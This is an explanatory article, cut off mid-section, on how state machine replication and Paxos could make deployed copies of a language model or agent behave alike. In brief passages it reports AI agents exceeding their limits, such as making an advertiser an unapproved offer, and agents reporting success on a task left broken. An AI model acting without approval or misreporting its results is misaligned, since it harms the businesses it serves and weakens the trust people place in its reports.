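# State machine replication and the agreement of deployed copies of an AI model

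## Language models, their copies, and what agreement between copies means

State machine replication is a method for keeping several computers in the same state. Every computer runs the same program and processes the same numbered list of inputs, called the log. A protocol such as Paxos gets the computers to agree on the log even when some of them crash. If the program is deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always give the same next state and output, then computers that have processed the same entries are in the same state. Database engineers have relied on this for decades. Companies that offer a large language model also run many machines loaded with the same model, which raises the question of whether state machine replication could make those machines behave alike.

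Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that a parcel arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop uses a language model to handle such messages and has connected it to the order database and a refund tool. The customer presses "send" twice, and the message reaches two copies of the model. A copy is any running instance of a deployed model together with the software that serves it. One copy approves the refund and the other refuses it, although the message, the shop's policy and the model are the same. What would have ruled out this disagreement?

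The case is invented, but the pattern is common. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tested AI agents on everyday office work. Its best agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted each of 94 tasks three times. It solved 84% of them at least once but only 50% all three times. On half of the tasks with mixed results, at least one failing run did something the task prohibited. In one task, some runs made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. These were repeated runs of one agent, but a customer whose second message goes to another copy faces much the same risk of inconsistent behavior.

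### How a language model answers a request

A language model consists of a large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. Software first splits the text into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the weights and the tokens to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Separate code, called the decoder, uses the logits to choose one token and appends it to the text. The computation then repeats on the longer text until the answer is complete.

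Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy version with a refund agent. Its vocabulary has only four tokens, one for each possible move: look up the order, escalate to a human, ask a question, deny the request. The logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A standard formula turns logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, and higher values flatten the distribution. At T = 1, the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always takes the token with the highest score, so here the agent looks up the order. A sampling decoder instead lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and takes the token whose segment contains it. A number below 0.637 selects a lookup, one between 0.637 and 0.839 selects an escalation, and about one draw in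 fifty selects a denial.

The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that returns the same number whenever it starts from the same seed and advances the same number of steps. The seed and step count together make up the sampler state. Sampling therefore looks random to the customer, but anyone who controls that state can repeat it exactly.

Servers make this loop more efficient in two ways. They keep intermediate results for the text already processed, called the KV cache, so that each new token does not require reprocessing everything before it. They also process requests from many users together in a batch. Both techniques can unintentionally affect an answer because they may change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers.

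Hydari and Iqbal give an inductive argument for what would make two copies produce the same text. Suppose both copies have the same weights and decoder and, before token n, the same text cₙ and the same sampler state Rₙ. If equal texts always produce equal logits, then both copies compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and choose the same token. After appending it, they have equal texts cₙ₊₁ and equal sampler states Rₙ₊₁, and the argument repeats. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) prove versions of this for real serving systems, where the KV cache must also match. Both proofs hold only for one fixed deployment. So if the two copies in the shop disagreed, either they began from different states or equal texts at some point produced unequal logits.

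### What a copy contains

The weights are the easiest part to keep the same across copies. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was a static file that never changed, and that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded it. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced his comment.

Copies of a model may not run on identical servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes running Claude on three families of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) while aiming to give users the same quality on each. That August, a routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Routing was "sticky", so a user who had been sent to a wrong server tended to stay there, while other users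 saw nothing unusual.

The same model name can also cover different services. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists what may vary when several companies host one openly published model, including the context window, the safety filters around the model, and the numerical precision of the weights. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), Suzuki sent each of 70 requests five times in a day, byte for byte the same, to each of fourteen commercial deployments. Claude Haiku 4.5's output varied on 31 of the 70 requests through Anthropic's own interface and on 2 through Amazon's.

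Then there is everything the copy has in front of it besides the customer's message. The operator supplies a system prompt, a block of standing instructions. There is the conversation so far, there may be stored memory from earlier conversations, and there are tools. Hydari and Iqbal write an agent's state at round r as

Sᵣ = (G, Cᵣ, Mᵣ, Toolsᵣ, Eᵣ)

where G is the user's goal, C the conversation, M memory and retrieved documents, and E the environment, which for the refund agent includes the order database, the clock and the support queue. In each round the model writes an output, the surrounding software parses it into an action, the action brings back an observation, and the observation becomes part of the next state. Suppose one copy queries the order database a second before the courier's damage report arrives and the other queries it a second after. The copies then work from different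 texts, and they may both be answering sensibly. No seed helps with that.

### Four grades of agreement

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates bitwise, distributional and semantic stability, while Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, distinguishes statistical, task-level and bitwise "reproducibility contracts". For copies of a model, four grades of agreement are useful.

| Grade | What two copies must have in common |
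|---|---|
| Bitwise agreement | Every bit of their internal state (KV cache and sampler state) and of their logits, at every step |
| Token agreement | The sequence of tokens they produce |
| Action agreement | What happens outside the model: the same decision, or the same tool call with the same arguments |
| Distributional agreement | The probability of each possible answer |

Classical replication promises the equivalent of bitwise agreement. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (He and Yu, 2026) describes replicas that, given identical inputs, pass through identical sequences of states and produce identical outputs. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the observable part of this agreement for language models. For a fixed model and deployment, the system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state produce logits and tokens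 that match bit for bit at every position both outputs reach. A shorter output must therefore be exactly the beginning of a longer one. *Vosti* adds that this is not a standard of correctness, since a system can meet it while producing the wrong logits every time. For example, two copies agree perfectly if both turn down a valid refund.

Token agreement can survive when bitwise agreement fails. If one copy in the toy example computes 2.4998 where the other computes 2.5, greedy decoding still picks the order lookup on both. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights on five inference engines, the programs that execute a model, and compared each with a reference implementation. Before the outputs diverged, the log-probabilities already differed slightly, for most engines by less than 0.01 on average. The tokens stayed the same until two candidates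 were close enough for the difference to change which one was picked.

Two copies can also take the same action but describe it differently. One writes "I have refunded your order", the other "Your money is on its way", and both call the refund tool with the same order number and amount. Suzuki asked each model to judge whether a medical device's documents met a requirement and to give a label, a reason and quoted evidence. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on all 70 requests, but through one route its stated reason changed on 14 of them. Such stable labels were unusual, since twelve of the fourteen deployments changed at least one label over two days. Measured agreement also depends on what counts as the action. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 requests but cited different passages as evidence on 23, and an auditor would care about both.

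Copies can agree in distribution and still produce the refund dispute. If each of two copies approves the request with probability 0.6 and they sample independently, they will contradict each other 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate over repeated runs. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. If approval is the right outcome here, the shop's agent scores 0.04.

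Agreement in a single case also doesn't show that two copies have the same output distribution. If one copy approves a request 60% of the time and another approves it 95% of the time, each will approve it more often than not. Agreement on actions guarantees equal distributions only if it holds for every request and every sampler state. Even then, only the distributions over actions must be equal, because the wording may still differ.

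Averages can be steadier than individual answers even without sampling. Verma tested three models on school mathematics problems under greedy decoding, with and without prefix caching, which reuses the KV cache between requests that begin with the same text. Turning on prefix caching changed the generated text on 34 to 47% of the problems. Mean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but between 1.1 and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right.

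### Which grade a use requires

When a copy fails partway through an answer, its KV cache is lost. *LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system in which a gateway keeps the prompt and all output so far for every unfinished request, and a surviving copy continues from there. The surviving copy doesn't have to reproduce the earlier tokens. It only has to continue in a way the failed copy might equally have done, and distributional agreement is enough for that. A system that kept only the original request would need token agreement, because the rerun would have to match text the customer had already read. The classical solution would be to keep exact copies of the internal state, but *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) points out that this is difficult because the state is short-lived and takes up a lot of scarce GPU memory.

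Auditing requires closer agreement. Verma reserves exact replay for debugging, forensic work and similar jobs, and his "bitwise replay" means identical tokens or output bytes, which is token agreement in the terms above. Suzuki's practical argument for exact replay is that if an auditor regenerates a stored assessment and it comes out the same, the recorded configuration demonstrably still produces it; if it changes after an update, the update is the cause. When a system varies from run to run, a single rerun supports neither conclusion. An engineer looking for the point where two runs first diverged must also compare the bits of the logits, since logits can differ long before tokens do. Many other tasks need neither kind of agreement. *LLM-42* (2026) limits the need to selected tasks such as evaluation, auditing and automated software tests, and counts variation as a benefit in creative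 writing.

A developer who tests one copy and deploys thousands is relying on distributional agreement over the kinds of request that the tests covered. That agreement can fail badly when copies run on different engines. In experiments by Pape and colleagues, one small reasoning model scored anywhere from 61.9% to 78.5% on the same mathematics test depending on the engine, with weights, hardware and greedy decoding held fixed. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts built to get around safety training, shifted by 8.9 percentage points. Some of the variation came from engines' default settings, which an operator could correct, but a safety result from one engine does not transfer to another without a check. *DiFR* (2025) describes one such check, by Gao and colleagues, which compares samples from a trusted copy with samples from a hosted service and needs no access to logits. According to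 *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a third of the hosted versions of Meta's Llama models that Gao and colleagues audited deviated from the reference weights.

Copies that act on a shared resource need action agreement when they handle the same case, but even that can be insufficient. If both of the shop's copies approve the refund and call the refund tool, their actions agree, but the shop pays twice. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, distinguish writes that overwrite a value, which are harmless to repeat, from writes that add an entry, where a repeat creates a second one. They also recorded a subtler failure between two agents with different jobs on one computing cluster. One agent was replacing a faulty version of some software wherever it was running, while the other was setting up a test instance of one of the affected services. The first agent listed the repairs to make before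 the test instance existed, and the second read the version number just before the repair. Both reported success, but the test instance was left with the faulty version. This could not have happened if either agent had finished before the other began. Across ten workloads with conflicts of this sort, agents without coordination passed 13% of trials.

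## How Paxos gives every copy the same log

In the refund example, a copy's answer may depend on whether it receives the courier's damage report before or after the customer's request. Giving every copy both messages in the same order is hard because the network can delay or lose messages, and any machine may crash halfway through. Paxos deals with these problems for a group of replicas, the copies or servers that take part in a replication protocol.

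### From clocks to a parliament

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) gave the first general method for getting every process to run the same commands in the same order. Each process keeps a counter, raises it between events, and stamps its messages with the current value. A process that receives a message moves its counter past the stamp. The processes sort commands by stamp and break ties by a fixed ranking of the processes, which gives a single order in which no command comes before one that caused it. Every process then runs the commands in that order on the same state machine, a program that maps its current state and one command to a next state and an output. Before running a command, a process must hear from every other process to be sure that no earlier command is still on its way, so one crash halts them all.

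Voting on each command separately doesn't work either. Lamport's *Reliable distributed multiprocess systems*, also from 1978, describes an airline with three computers that grants a seat when two of them vote "yes". Three customers ask at once for the last two seats, and each computer votes for two of the requests. If each request gets two votes, the airline sells three seats. Before granting seats, the computers need to agree on which requests came first. Schneider's *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach* (1990) reduced the task to two requirements: every working replica receives every command, and all of them process the commands in the same relative order.

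Engineers at Lamport's laboratory had built a file system called Echo, which they claimed would stay consistent through any number of crashes and keep working as long as a majority of its processors ran. Lamport recalls in his note on *The Part-Time Parliament* that he thought this was impossible. Trying to prove it led him to Paxos, an algorithm that did what the engineers had claimed. He submitted the result in 1990, and it was published as Lamport (1998), *The Part-Time Parliament*, a mock archaeological report on an island whose legislators often leave the chamber. Many readers found the Greek setting hard to follow, so Lamport (2001), *Paxos Made Simple*, explained the algorithm again in ordinary prose.

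### Filling one slot

Each numbered position in the log is called a slot and holds one command. The core of Paxos chooses the command for a single slot. It assumes that replicas may run at any speed, crash and restart, and that messages may arrive late, twice or never. It also assumes that messages are never corrupted and that every replica follows the protocol.

If one replica made every decision, its crash would stop the whole system. Paxos instead has all the replicas vote, and a command wins the slot when a majority has accepted it. If each replica could accept only once, the vote could get stuck. Suppose two of five replicas accept the refund request, two accept the damage report, and the fifth crashes. The other four can't tell whether the fifth completed a majority, or for which command. Replicas must therefore be able to accept again, and the protocol must prevent a later round from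 overturning an earlier decision.

Paxos does this with ballot numbers. Each attempt to fill the slot has a ballot number, and no two replicas use the same one. With five replicas, A can use 1, 6, 11 and so on, B can use 2, 7, 12, and E can use 5, 10, 15. The replica making the attempt is called the proposer, and each attempt has two phases.

1. **Prepare and promise.** The proposer picks a ballot number n higher than any it has used and sends "prepare n" to a majority. A replica that has not already answered a prepare message numbered n or higher replies with a promise to accept nothing numbered below n from then on. It also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted so far, if any.
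2. **Accept and accepted.** Once a majority has promised, the proposer sends "accept n" together with a command. If any reply reported an earlier proposal, the command must be the one from the highest-numbered proposal reported. The proposer may use its own command only if none of the replies reported anything. A replica accepts unless it has since promised a higher number.

The replicas have chosen a command when a majority has accepted the same proposal. This can be true before any single replica knows it.

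### Five replicas, two proposers and a crash

Suppose slot 1 is empty. Replica A has received the customer's refund request, and replica E has received the courier's damage report. Both try to fill the slot. (A proposer also sends its messages to itself.)

| Step | Message or event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends "prepare 1" to A, B and C | All three promise; none has accepted anything |
| 2 | A sends "accept 1, refund request" to A, B and C | A and B accept; the network delays the message to C |
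| 3 | E sends "prepare 5" to C, D and E | All three promise; none has accepted anything |
| 4 | E sends "accept 5, damage report" to C, D and E | All three accept, so slot 1 now belongs to the damage report |
| 5 | E crashes before the replies from C and D arrive | No running replica knows the outcome |
| 6 | The delayed message from step 2 reaches C | C has promised 5 and ignores it |
| 7 | A gives up waiting and sends "prepare 6" to A, B and C | A and B report the refund request (ballot 1); C reports the damage report (ballot 5) |
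| 8 | A sends "accept 6, damage report" to A, B and C | All three accept; A announces the result |

A more obvious rule, proposing the command that most replies name, would fail at step 7. Two of the three replies name the refund request, so A would propose it again, and A, B and C would then choose a second command for a slot that already had one. Because A goes by the ballot number instead, it completes E's work without ever learning that E had succeeded. The refund request goes into slot 2.

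A replica has to write its promises and acceptances to disk before it replies. In the example, if C had crashed after step 4, lost its records and restarted before step 6, it would have accepted the late message. The refund request would then have had a majority of A, B and C, although C, D and E had already chosen the damage report.

### Why one slot cannot get two commands

A quorum is a set of replicas large enough that any two such sets share a member. Majorities qualify, since any two groups of three out of five replicas must overlap. Other definitions work too. On Lamport's island, fat priests left the chamber less often than thin ones, so for a time a quorum was any group with more than half of the priests' total weight.

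The proof that Paxos is safe rests on this overlap. Suppose a quorum Q has accepted the proposal with ballot number m and command v. If any proposal with a higher number carries a different command, let n be the lowest such number. The proposer of n must have collected promises from some quorum, and that quorum shares at least one replica, r, with Q. Replica r accepted m before it promised n, because after the promise it would have refused m. Its reply to the proposer therefore reported a proposal numbered m or higher. So the highest number k among all the replies satisfies

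m ≤ k < n

Every proposal numbered from m to n − 1 carries v, because n is the lowest exception. Proposal k therefore carries v, so the proposer of n had to adopt v under the rule. This contradicts the assumption that n is an exception, so no exception exists.

The argument doesn't depend on clocks or delays, so late messages can't break it. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to write machine-checked proofs for Multi-Paxos, the version of Paxos that fills a whole log, and for several later protocols. The proofs cover a model of each protocol, so a person still has to check that the model matches the code that runs. The work also exposed four previously unreported flaws in two of the later protocols. Two of the flaws were in EPaxos Revisited, where replicas work out the order of commands from records of which depend on which. To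 save time, a replica skips any command that appears to come after the one it is working on. But the record it relied on could still change, or skipping the command could make the replica miss another that it still had to process. Two replicas could then process commands in opposite orders even though the order mattered.

### From one slot to a log

Each slot in the log needs its own run of the protocol. Running both phases for every command would be slow, but the first phase doesn't involve the command, so a proposer can send a single prepare message covering every slot it does not know to be filled. Each replica can answer with a single message, since it has accepted proposals in only finitely many slots. The replicas elect one replica as leader to do this. From then on, the leader gives each incoming command the next free slot and runs only the second phase, which takes three message delays,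 for the leader's proposal, the replies and the announcement. Raft is a later design with the same purpose, and Bieniusa's *Programming Distributed Systems* teaches it as a consensus algorithm for replicated state machines.

A leader may propose the command for slot 142 before it knows the outcome for slot 141, and if it then crashes, it may leave a gap in the log. Lamport gives the example of a new leader that knows the commands in slots 1–134, 138 and 139. It learns from the replies to its prepare message that proposals were accepted in slots 135 and 140, so it completes those two. Slots 136 and 137 are still empty, and no replica may process 138 until they are filled. The leader fills both with a "no-op", a command that changes nothing, and assigns the next client's command to slot 141.

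According to the 1998 paper, waiting commands stay out of the gap because a client may have sent one in response to an entry later in the log. Suppose slot 138 holds a policy change and a customer writes in to complain about it. If the complaint went into slot 136, every replica would process it before the change.

A replica that has been down asks the others for the entries it missed and processes them in order. Replaying years of entries takes too long, so replicas also save snapshots. In Lamport's parliament, the legislators replaced their full record of decrees with a law book, which gave the current state of the law and the number of the last decree it reflected, plus a list of the past week's decrees. A legislator with a book complete through decree 1299 who heard of decree 1302 noted it at the back and waited for 1300 and 1301.

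When a new replica is sent a snapshot while the system runs, it could miss a command that reaches the sending replica after the snapshot is taken but before the new replica begins to receive commands itself. In Schneider's procedure, the sender therefore forwards commands after the snapshot until the new replica receives them directly.

The list of replicas can be part of the state, so that commands in the log change it, just as an entry might tell every copy to switch to new weights. The change has to take effect a few slots later, because the replicas need to know who may vote on a slot before they vote on it. A mistaken change can be impossible to reverse. On Lamport's island, a scribe's error in a decree meant to honor drowned sailors made them the only members of parliament, so nobody could pass a decree to correct it.

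Replicas with the same log may have reached different points in it. A merchant on the island asks a legislator whether he may buy black goats. Decree 77 has just allowed it, but the legislator's ledger ends at 76, so the legislator says no. A shop whose copies were at different points in one log would have the same problem, even if no copy was faulty. The system can prevent this by entering the question in the log as a command, or by sending with it the number of a slot that the answering replica must have reached. Skipping such steps for speed is risky. In Bodega, a recent protocol that Burgelin and colleagues examined, an optional shortcut allowed one replica to return a newly written value, after which the leader could answer a later read as if the write had never happened.

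Paxos also does not detect when two messages are the same request. If the customer presses "send" twice, both messages can get slots. Systems usually prevent this by attaching an identifier to each request so that replicas can skip repeats. Bodega's code had a flaw here too. When a client received no reply in time, it sent the request again under a new identifier, so the replicas could carry out the write twice even though they agreed on the order.

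### How many failures, and how long a wait

Let n be the number of replicas and f the number of crash faults the system must survive, where a crash fault means that a replica stops. Since f replicas may never answer, a quorum can have at most n − f members. Two quorums of that size are certain to overlap only if 2(n − f) is greater than n, which gives n > 2f. Surviving f crashes therefore takes at least 2f + 1 replicas, so one crash requires three and two crashes require five. Burgelin and colleagues tested five replicas under 20,000 requests per second, crashing the leader after five seconds and another replica at twenty. After each crash, their new protocol recovered at least 90% of its earlier throughput within about three seconds. The older protocols in the test also kept running on the remaining three replicas, the fewest that form a majority of five.

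A replica with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including sending false reports, so an overlap of one replica between quorums is not enough. In the table above, C is the only member common to the two quorums. If C had falsely reported at step 7 that it had accepted nothing, A would have proposed the refund request again, and with C's vote the slot would have had two commands. Two quorums must share more than f replicas so that at least one shared replica is honest. Quorums of n − f replicas overlap in at least 2(n − f) − n, or n − 2f, replicas, and requiring this to exceed f gives n > 3f. Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić (2016) also assume this in *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication*. The minimum is therefore 3f + 1 replicas, or four to tolerate one Byzantine fault. Plain Paxos does not offer this protection at any size, because its replicas trust each other's reports.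 Barbara Liskov's group at MIT built protocols for both kinds of fault, and Liskov traces the development from Viewstamped Replication, which handled crashes in the 1980s, to PBFT, which handled Byzantine faults in the late 1990s.

These numbers needn't apply to the copies of a model. Lamport separates the replicas that vote on a slot from those that only learn the result, so five ordinary servers could keep the log for thousands of GPU machines.

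Even with enough working replicas, Paxos isn't guaranteed to finish. Suppose A completes phase one with ballot 1, and E completes it with ballot 5 before A's accept messages arrive. The replicas reject A's proposal, so A completes phase one again with ballot 6 before E's accept messages arrive, and E has to move to 10. This can repeat forever. A single leader would end the cycle, but choosing one has the same problem, because a replica that has heard nothing from the leader cannot distinguish a crashed leader from a slow one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that when messages can take arbitrarily long, every deterministic agreement protocol has some run that never ends, even if only one process may crash.

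In practice replicas use timeouts, which work once delays stay within some bound. Lamport gives an example for his island, where delivering a message takes four minutes and acting on it takes seven. Once a majority stays in the chamber and only one priest is starting ballots, every priest present has the decree in his ledger within 99 minutes. If the timeouts fail and two replicas both act as leader, the log may stop growing for a while, but no slot gets two commands.

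Lamport's legislators would pass any decree anyone proposed. Replicas in Paxos likewise vote based on ballot numbers, and no step of the protocol depends on what a command means. Cachin and colleagues call this "agreement on the input". Every copy in the shop will now receive the damage report in slot 1 and the refund request in slot 2. Whether the copies then give the customer the same answer depends on how each one processes those entries.

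## The replication guarantee and its premises

Proving that copies with a shared log give the same answers requires a short theorem with three premises. Paxos guarantees only part of one of them.

Cachin and colleagues write one step of a state machine as a function:

execute(s, o) = (s′, r)

Here s is the current state, o the command, s′ the next state and r the response. In the shop, s might record that the courier has reported damage, o might be the customer's refund request, and r would then be "approved".

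### The theorem

Suppose replicas A and B each process a log of k commands, o₁ to oₖ. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be their states after slot i. The premises are:

1. Both replicas start in the same state, so a₀ = b₀.
2. Both replicas process identical and complete commands in the same order. "Complete" means that a command contains everything the step uses apart from the state.
3. The step is deterministic. Whenever the state and the command are the same, execute returns the same next state and the same response.

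It follows that aₖ = bₖ and that A and B gave the same response in every slot.

The proof is by induction on the log. Premise 1 covers the empty log. Suppose the replicas agree after slot i − 1, so that aᵢ₋₁ = bᵢ₋₁. By premise 2, both apply execute to oᵢ next. By premise 3, equal states and equal commands give equal responses and equal next states, so aᵢ = bᵢ. The argument repeats up to slot k, and it covers any number of replicas because it applies to every pair of them.

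The proof does not depend on what the commands mean or how large the state is, so it applies to both a counter and a model with a trillion weights. Very small machines are therefore enough to show what goes wrong when a premise fails.

### Breaking the premises one at a time

For premise 1, take a machine that pays refunds out of a budget. Replica B has started from an old snapshot.

```
state: budget (100 on A, 80 on B)
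refund(x): if x ≤ budget, subtract x and reply "paid"; otherwise reply "refused"
```

If the command is refund(90), A pays and B refuses. If it is refund(70), both pay, and the fault stays hidden until a later refund is large enough to expose it. When a premise fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but the replicas may still give the same answers, so a few matching answers are weak evidence that two replicas share a state.

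Premise 2 has two halves. The first concerns order:

```
state: damaged = no
report(): set damaged to yes; claim(): reply "paid" if damaged is yes, otherwise "refused"
```

A replica that processes the report first pays the claim, while a replica that processes the claim first refuses it. Both end with damaged = yes, so an engineer who compared only their final states would not see that they had decided the claim differently.

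The second half concerns completeness:

```
state: bought = 1 March
claim(): reply "paid" if today is at most 30 days after bought, otherwise "refused"
```

Replicas A and B have the same log, but A processes the claim late on 31 March and B processes it just after midnight. A pays the claim and B refuses it because the step uses the current date, which is in neither the command nor the state.

For premise 3, let the machine toss a coin:

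```
state: paid = 0
claim(): toss a coin; on heads add 1 to paid and reply "paid", on tails reply "refused"
```

After ten claims, the chance that two replicas have given the same ten replies is 1 in 1,024.

One could also treat the coin as a missing part of the command and say that premise 2 fails. Where to draw the line is a practical matter. In an example from Princeton lecture slides, the main server makes a random() function deterministic by starting its generator from a seed and sending that seed to the backup. The coin then becomes an input that the replicas share. Premise 3 then covers only the variation that nobody can easily record, such as the order in which parallel threads finish.

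### Lagging replicas

The theorem compares replicas after the same number of slots, but a replica may lag behind the others. According to the textbook *The Computer System Trail* (2026), such replicas will eventually reach the same state. If A has processed 140 slots and B has processed 135, then b₁₃₅ = a₁₃₅, so B's answer is the one A would have given five slots earlier.

Suppose the courier's report goes into slot 136 and the shop confirms at 10:00 that the report has arrived. At 10:01 the customer asks about it, and B answers that there is no damage report. All three premises hold, but the service does not meet a stronger condition, linearizability. Burgelin and colleagues define this to mean that the responses all clients see must fit a single sequential execution of their commands that preserves the real-time order between clients. The confirmation came before the question, so no sequential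 execution that preserves this order can produce B's answer.

A fair test of whether copies agree therefore compares them at the same slot, because comparing them at the same moment would flag a healthy but slow replica as divergent.

Cachin and colleagues define a replicated state machine by agreement, termination and correctness. Agreement means that all correct replicas execute the same sequence of commands with the same outputs. Termination means that each command a correct replica executes eventually produces an output, but the definition sets no deadline. Correctness requires only that every state and response be the one the `execute` function returns, even if that response is wrong.

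### A model server and an agent as state machines

A server that runs a language model fits the definition with little trouble. Its state consists of the weights W, the histories H of its open conversations, and the sampler state R. A command is a new message with the identifier of its conversation, and one step runs the whole token loop until the reply r is complete:

execute((W, H, R), o) = ((W, H′, R′), r)

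H′ is H with the message and the reply added, and R′ is the sampler state after all the draws. The KV cache is also part of the state, unless the server can rebuild it bit for bit from the weights and the history. Hydari and Iqbal's induction over tokens is now part of a single step of the induction over slots. If equal texts always give equal logits, their argument proves premise 3 for the server, and the theorem covers the rest of the log.

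An agent is harder to model as a state machine because part of what it works with lies outside the machine. Schneider discussed this problem before language models existed, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, using the example of a controller that reads a sensor and adjusts an actuator, such as a valve. If the controller is a loop that reads the sensor, computes a setting and sends it out, it isn't a state machine, because the settings depend on how fast the loop runs. Schneider's solution is to move the loop into a separate client, which reads the sensor and sends the reading to the state machine as a request. The state machine then computes the new setting from that reading and its past settings.

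The refund agent needs the same treatment. When it queries the order database in the middle of a step, it is the loop that Schneider rules out. The remedy is to end the step at the query, let a separate program run it, and enter the result in the log as the next command:

| Slot | Command | Output of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, tool descriptions and seed | None |
| 2 | Customer's message, with the time of arrival | Request to look up the order |
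| 3 | Result of the lookup: delivered, damage reported | Request to refund $40 |
| 4 | Result from the refund tool: paid | Reply to the customer |

Any replica that processes these four commands can reach the same point in the conversation. It can't rebuild the order database or the bank account that way, and *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why replication is difficult to apply directly to agents.

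### Requests that need no agreed order

Many uses of a model need no consensus at all. Suppose the weights are fixed, inference is deterministic, and each request carries its full conversation and its own seed. Many hosted models already receive the whole conversation with every request. The histories and the sampler state then drop out of the server's state, and the step becomes

execute(W, o) = (W, F(W, o))

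where F is the computation that produces the reply. The state never changes, so the reply to o is the same whether o is the server's first request or its millionth. Two copies with the same weights will agree on o even if they have no other request in common. A load balancer can send each request to any free copy, and Paxos would add delay without adding agreement.

This is a special case of two shortcuts in Schneider's tutorial. If replicas fail only by crashing, a request that changes no state needs to reach only one working replica. If two requests commute, replicas may process them in either order. Burgelin and colleagues define two commands as commuting if, from any starting state, their order affects neither the final state nor either command's response. In the toy machine, the report and the claim leave the same final state in either order, but they conflict because the response to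 the claim depends on the order.

Whether requests commute can depend on quantities. Schneider's example is a machine that counts votes and announces a candidate who reaches a threshold. With 100 voters, one vote each and a threshold of 51, only one candidate can reach it, so the votes can arrive in any order. With a threshold of 40, two candidates could reach it, and the order might decide which one the machine announces. Refunds from a shared budget work the same way. If the shop has $100 left, it can process claims for $40 and $50 in either order. If the claims are for $60 and $50, the order matters because the second claim gets nothing.

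For a deployed model, order matters when requests share something that changes. Two messages in one conversation ("cancel the order", "no, keep it") need an order, but separate conversations can have separate logs with no order between them. Requests that use a memory shared by all copies need a common order. If one copy stores a note that a customer has made false claims before, the reply to another request that reads the memory may depend on whether it does so before or after the note is stored. An update to the model's weights also needs to be ordered relative to nearly every request. A shared random number generator makes order matter in a less obvious way, because each reply uses up some of the numbers and changes which ones the next customer's reply gets. Giving each request its own seed removes this dependence.

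### Hidden inputs

Even when a request does not need to be ordered, its result must not depend on hidden inputs. Schneider requires the outputs of a state machine to depend only on the sequence of requests, "independent of time and any other activity in a system". A function that also reads some hidden value h has the form execute(s, o, h). It can be deterministic in all three arguments and still give two replicas different results, because the log fixes only o. The designer has to put h into the command or fix it in the starting state.

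For language models and agents, the list of such values is long.

| Hidden input | How copies come to differ | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Clock readings and timers | They process the command at different times | The time to use; the end of a timer as a command |
| Retrieved documents | The collection changes between searches, or the searches differ | The retrieved text |
| Tool results | The outside system changes between calls | The result that one call returned |
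| Seeds and new identifiers | Each copy generates its own | The seed or the identifier |
| System prompt and template | Software adds or changes text | The final text that the model reads |

The other requests in a server's batch belong on the list too when they affect rounding.

Agreeing on even one clock reading can take considerable design. The client usually can't choose the time for a command, because it doesn't know which other commands will come first. The leader can attach a time before the replicas vote on the command, and every replica then uses that time, however late it processes the command. A replicated file server might also require each new time to exceed all earlier ones, a rule every replica can apply from its own state. If some replicas may be Byzantine, a leader could attach a false time. For values such as sensor readings, Schneider suggests collecting 2f + 1 of them,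 where at most f are faulty, and taking the median, which is either a correct reading or lies between two correct ones. Retrieved documents have no such median, so the replicas have to agree on one copy of the text.

In an example from He and Yu, two agents receive the same report of a computer system failure but retrieve different records of past deployments. One concludes that going back to the previous version is safe, and the other that it would break a database migration. A log containing only the failure report would omit the records that led them to different conclusions.

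ActiveGraph, a program for running agents from an event log, has rules against hidden inputs. According to *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026), an agent's code may not read the clock, draw random numbers or create identifiers directly. It may contact the outside world only through the program's own tool and model functions, which record the results, and it may not depend on global data that changes between runs. The program doesn't check the code in advance. Code that breaks a rule works normally the first time, and the fault can't be detected then because there is no other run to compare it with. The fault appears only when someone runs the log again in strict mode and an event fails to match.

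### The date in the prompt

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's text differs between three types of Nvidia GPU under greedy decoding. They happened to find a hidden input to one of the models, Meta's Llama 3.2. Its prompt template, the pattern in which software wraps a message before the model reads it, writes a date into the system prompt.

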